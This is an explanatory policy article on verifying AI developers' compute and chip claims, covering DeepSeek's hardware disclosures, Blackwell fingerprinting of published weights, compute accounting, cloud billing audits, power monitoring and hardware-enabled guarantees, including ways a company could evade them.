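DeepSeek released more figures that September for R1, a reasoning model built on V3. It said that training R1 cost $294,000 and mainly used H800s, according to CNews' *Невзирая на санкции и запреты* (2026). That sum excludes the cost of V3. DeepSeek also acknowledged that it owned A100s, an older chip that BIS had restricted, and had used them in preparatory experiments. So the company had other relevant chips, as critics suspected, but this doesn't contradict what it had said about V3.

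Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 report, partly supports DeepSeek's claim that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Traces in V3's published weights match Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. But they match the H100 and H200 equally well, so they can't confirm that DeepSeek used H800s rather than H100s. BIS had already restricted the H100, but Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until BIS restricted it too in 2023. Unemployment Labs also estimated that training V3 would have taken 2,000 to 2,500 chips. This is close to DeepSeek's figure, but the estimate depends on the amount of training data, which only DeepSeek has reported.

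### Signs of Blackwell chips in 2026

The dispute now concerns Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which succeeded Hopper and which the company may not ship to China. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew, and expected DeepSeek to remove the technical traces (The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*). DeepSeek did not respond, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the circumstances (Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*). The White House adviser Michael Kratsios, citing American intelligence, also accused another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of using banned Nvidia chips (UA.News' *Study finds Blackwell traces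 in Chinese AI models*).

None of these officials published technical evidence, but Unemployment Labs did. Its head, the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, used the random-looking numbers that developers fill a new model with before training. A program generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed. The chip divides this work among its processor cores, so where each number ends up depends on how many cores the chip has. Hopper chips have 132, and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Training changes most of the numbers but leaves some almost untouched. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for any that would reproduce the nearly unchanged numbers.

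Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips. Their best matches were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above the random level, while Unemployment Labs expected the best accidental match in such a large search to be about eight above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that DePue used a real Blackwell chip to reproduce 461 of 469 selected rows of numbers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 445 of them exactly. An H100 could not reproduce these rows.

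This is strong evidence about which chip generated the starting numbers, but a developer could generate those numbers on a few Blackwells and train the model on something else. It also can't show where the chips were, and before November 2026 a Chinese company might have rented them legally in another country. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results, but he has not named the researchers. Soha reported in mid-November that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

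The method may also stop working now that developers know about it. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* explains that the match disappeared when the researchers changed the number of cores or threads in their reconstruction. A developer that wanted to hide its use of a banned chip could therefore generate its starting numbers on a permitted one. It could also keep its weights private, since the method works only on published models.

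Even an honest developer may find it hard to name a single type of chip behind a model. Moonshot built Kimi K2.7-Code on weights from its Hopper period, but a small part of the model matches a Blackwell chip. A declaration would need to list the chips used at each stage.

Some Chinese developers and officials are keen to publicise work on domestic chips, but outsiders find those claims no easier to check. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a large DeepSeek model had been post-trained on 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines a model after the main stage of training, so this claim could be true even if DeepSeek did the main stage on Blackwells. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers were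 still struggling with training, which is much more complex than running a finished model.

DeepSeek reportedly plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main chip for training its V5 model in 2027 (Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). If it does, American sales and shipping records will be little help in checking DeepSeek's statements about V5, because no American company will have sold it the chips.

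### Compute accounting

To check whether a developer's declared figure is more than plausible, a government could compare the declared work with all the work the developer's chips could have done, a method called compute accounting. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a data centre that keeps a register of its chips' activities, lets others verify it, and uses it to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain the method in more detail in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not been peer reviewed. Both papers address treaties between rival governments, but the same steps would work for rules on companies.

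Suppose that a developer has 10,000 chips and has to account for 30 days. Inspectors count the chips and compare their serial numbers with sales records. Running without a break, the chips could work for

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours.

The inspectors then measure how much of that time the chips were in use. Baker and colleagues suggest putting an electricity meter on each server's power supply, with cameras and tamper-evident seals to stop the operator from bypassing it. In this example, the meters show that all the chips were in use throughout.

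Next, the developer lists its jobs and hands over the evidence for each, such as the code, the training data and copies of the model saved along the way. The inspectors re-run a random sample of this work to see whether they get the same results. If the jobs pass, the account might look like this:

| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Total use, according to the meters | 7,200,000 |
| Declared training of a new model | 4,000,000 |
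| Declared work for customers | 2,000,000 |
| Declared tests and experiments | 500,000 |
| Unexplained | 700,000 |

At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a little faster than DeepSeek's chips, the unexplained hours could supply

700,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP.

This gap is nearly a third of the compute needed to train V3. It is far too little to train a secret model above the EU threshold, but a developer that left the same gap every month could finish one in ten months. Inspectors therefore have to add up the gaps over time.

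The gap also grows with the number of chips. A developer with 100,000 chips that explained the same 90% of its chip-hours would have enough unexplained compute to train a 10²⁵ FLOP model every month. To reduce that to 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have to explain about 99%. So as data centres grow, developers have to account for their compute more precisely, even if the rule doesn't change.

The remainder may have an innocent explanation, such as a crashed job, a test that an engineer forgot to record, or a meter error. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with an unclear result should ask for clarification, then investigate further, before moving to stronger measures such as a temporary halt. The developer could also reduce the number of chips it has to account for. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connections between small groups of chips, with 128 chips in each group, for example.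 Each group could still be used to answer users' questions, which needs little outside traffic, but the groups would be very inefficient at training a large model together.

### Ways to pad the account

A dishonest developer could try to overstate the chip-hours a declared job used by running it at full speed and claiming that it ran slowly. The work on V3 would take 2.66 million chip-hours at DeepSeek's reported speed, but only 1.83 million at 500 trillion operations a second. A developer that reported the first figure but used only the second would have about 840,000 chip-hours for undeclared work.

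To prevent this, inspectors could ignore the declared hours and work out how long each job should take on well-run chips. Baker and colleagues note that developers commonly reach about half their chips' theoretical maximum performance when training models. But an honest developer with poor software would then appear to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help such developers become more efficient, which would also lower their electricity bills.

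A developer could also declare a job that it never ran. Inspectors would try to catch this by re-running samples of the declared training. Suppose the developer of a model like V3 saved a copy every hour, about 1,300 in all. The inspectors could pick 13 hours at random, re-run each one from its saved copy, and check whether the declared code and data produce roughly the next copy. This would take about 27,000 chip-hours, or 1% of the original run. If the developer had invented a tenth of the hours, the inspectors would have a 75% chance (1 − 0.9¹³) of picking at least one invented hour.

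However, a skilled developer might fabricate saved copies that pass the test without having done the training. Baker and colleagues list tests for such fakes among the problems researchers still have to solve. A developer could also claim to have repeated a calculation, perhaps because of a crash, when it ran it only once. Both declared calculations would give the right answer when inspectors re-ran them, so the inspectors would also have to check whether the developer had needed to repeat the work.

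Inspectors who re-run a job need the model, data and code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. One solution is a small "trusted cluster" that both sides control. The inspectors supply and guard the computers so they can rely on the results, and the developer controls what information leaves the building, which may be only a pass or a fail. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers of this kind "a tall order" between rival states. A national regulator that already handles companies' secrets might find it easier to set up such a cluster.

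### A cloud provider's billing records

Developers that rent their chips leave a second set of records with the cloud provider. IAPS proposes using these in "compute provisioning audits", in which the provider would report each large customer's total twice a year, using the formula

FLOP = maximum speed × share of that speed achieved × seconds × number of chips.

The provider has good records of how many chips a customer used and for how long, because it charges for them, but it may have to guess what share of their maximum speed the chips reached. If DeepSeek had rented its chips for V3, and the provider had assumed that they ran at 30% to 50% of their 16-bit maximum, it would have estimated a total of 2.8 to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU threshold. For a model close to the threshold, a range this wide could leave it unclear whether the model had crossed it.

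These records give officials a second source, as an employer's wage reports do in Denmark. A provider would have to forgo payment or disguise it to leave chip-hours off its invoices, and it could lose the customer if it reported too many. IAPS acknowledges that companies can falsify records, and rates the audits as moderately effective because a sophisticated customer can get around them.

A developer can make its compute claims harder to check against cloud providers' records by renting from several providers that don't know about one another. IAPS suggests that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. A developer can also buy its own chips and avoid providers altogether. DeepSeek described the chips that trained V3 as its own cluster, so there may never have been any invoices to compare with its claim. Audits of providers could cover large American developers better, because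 they often use another company's data centres.

### Watching the power and the traffic

Inspectors' work would be easier if they could tell what chips were doing without seeing the code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) reviewed software that tries to distinguish AI training from other work. The software worked well in data centres whose operators cooperated, but nobody had systematically tested it against operators who deliberately disguised their work. Total power use was also an ambiguous sign of training, because a climate simulation can use as much electricity as a training run.

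*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether disguised training can be detected from the electric current flowing into a GPU. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of this current while the GPU was idle, training a model or answering questions. He taught a program to recognise the permitted activities, idling and answering questions, and to raise an alarm if the current looked unfamiliar. The program needed no examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short periods of training, even when Kimpson used five different methods to disguise them. When he alternated secret training with permitted work, a version that monitored the current continuously caught all 188 attempts, typically within three seconds.

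The system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if each of 10,000 chips produced false alarms that often, inspectors would face about 27,000 a day. They could ignore alarms from single chips, since a large training run should set off thousands at once.

The system also depends on the operator running only permitted work during the initial recording. When the operator secretly trained a model during this recording, the program learned to treat training as normal and could then fail to flag it. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely, so Kimpson's method still needs a period in which they can verify the operator's declarations by other means.

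*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a simpler arrangement, with one meter for the whole site. Chips that train a model together repeat the same cycle, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm, about once a second in one example. Answering users' questions produces no such rhythm, so an inspector might be able to detect training from outside the building. But equipment that smooths out power swings at that frequency would also remove the signal, and an operator could install it to hide training.

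*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would store timestamped hashes of all data entering and leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, which changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal its contents. If inspectors later asked about a certain day, the operator would have to declare jobs that matched the stored hashes, so it couldn't invent a new history. The inspectors would still have to decide whether the declared jobs were allowed.

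### What is ready to use

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building compute accounting into the hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. The processors in thousands of enclosures could combine their records and sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than a certain number of FLOP", without revealing the exact number. If someone tried to open an enclosure, it would erase its secret signing key. Governments could also program the second processor to block forbidden work, so the system would enforce rules directly as well as check declarations.

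Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that developers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. The table compares it with the other proposals.

| Proposal | What it could verify | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
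| Inspecting sites and counting chips | How many chips a known site has | Available now | Doesn't reveal what the chips compute |
| Auditing cloud bills (IAPS) | How much computing each customer rented | About a year, according to IAPS | Customers who use several providers or their own chips |
| Re-running samples (Baker and colleagues) | Whether the developer did a declared job | Needs trusted clusters and tests for faked results | Requires access to secret models and data |
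| Monitoring electric current (Kimpson) | Whether chips are training when they shouldn't be | Small experiment | Depends on an honest first recording |
| Guarantee processors (Petrie and colleagues) | Total training compute, among other things | Needs years of development | Doesn't cover chips without the enclosure |

Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually build six largely independent ways to verify compliance with such rules. They also conclude that operators could probably get around the three technical ones until research makes substantial progress. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies, and governments could start using them with little preparation.

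### Chips left out of the account

All of these checks start from a list of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assumes that governments have already gathered the chips into monitored sites, and proposes auditing declared training runs afterwards to catch false declarations. An audit of 10,000 declared chips could find no discrepancies even if the developer had trained another model on 5,000 undeclared chips.

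A hidden site could also make the declared one more useful. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that a developer could do forbidden research on a small secret cluster, then apply what it learned in a large training run at a monitored site. Inspectors would find that every chip-hour at the monitored site matched a declared job. If they reviewed the code, they might notice an unfamiliar training method, but they would not learn where it came from.

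Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced chips, while a developer can link many small, inconspicuous sites over the internet. Inspectors would compare the number of chips a foundry made with the number owners declared, and look for any undeclared chips. This is much harder for the millions of chips that companies have already sold, and harder still when the foundry is in a country that won't share its figures.

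Hidden sites also need people to build and run them. Baker and colleagues point out that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, and that construction workers, chip suppliers and accountants may also know about an undeclared site. They suggest asking employees to check the parts of a declaration that concern their own work. An engineer who had spent months training a model would notice if the declaration omitted it. Whether the engineer would tell an inspector depends on loyalty and fear, and a government determined to protect a secret project could influence both.
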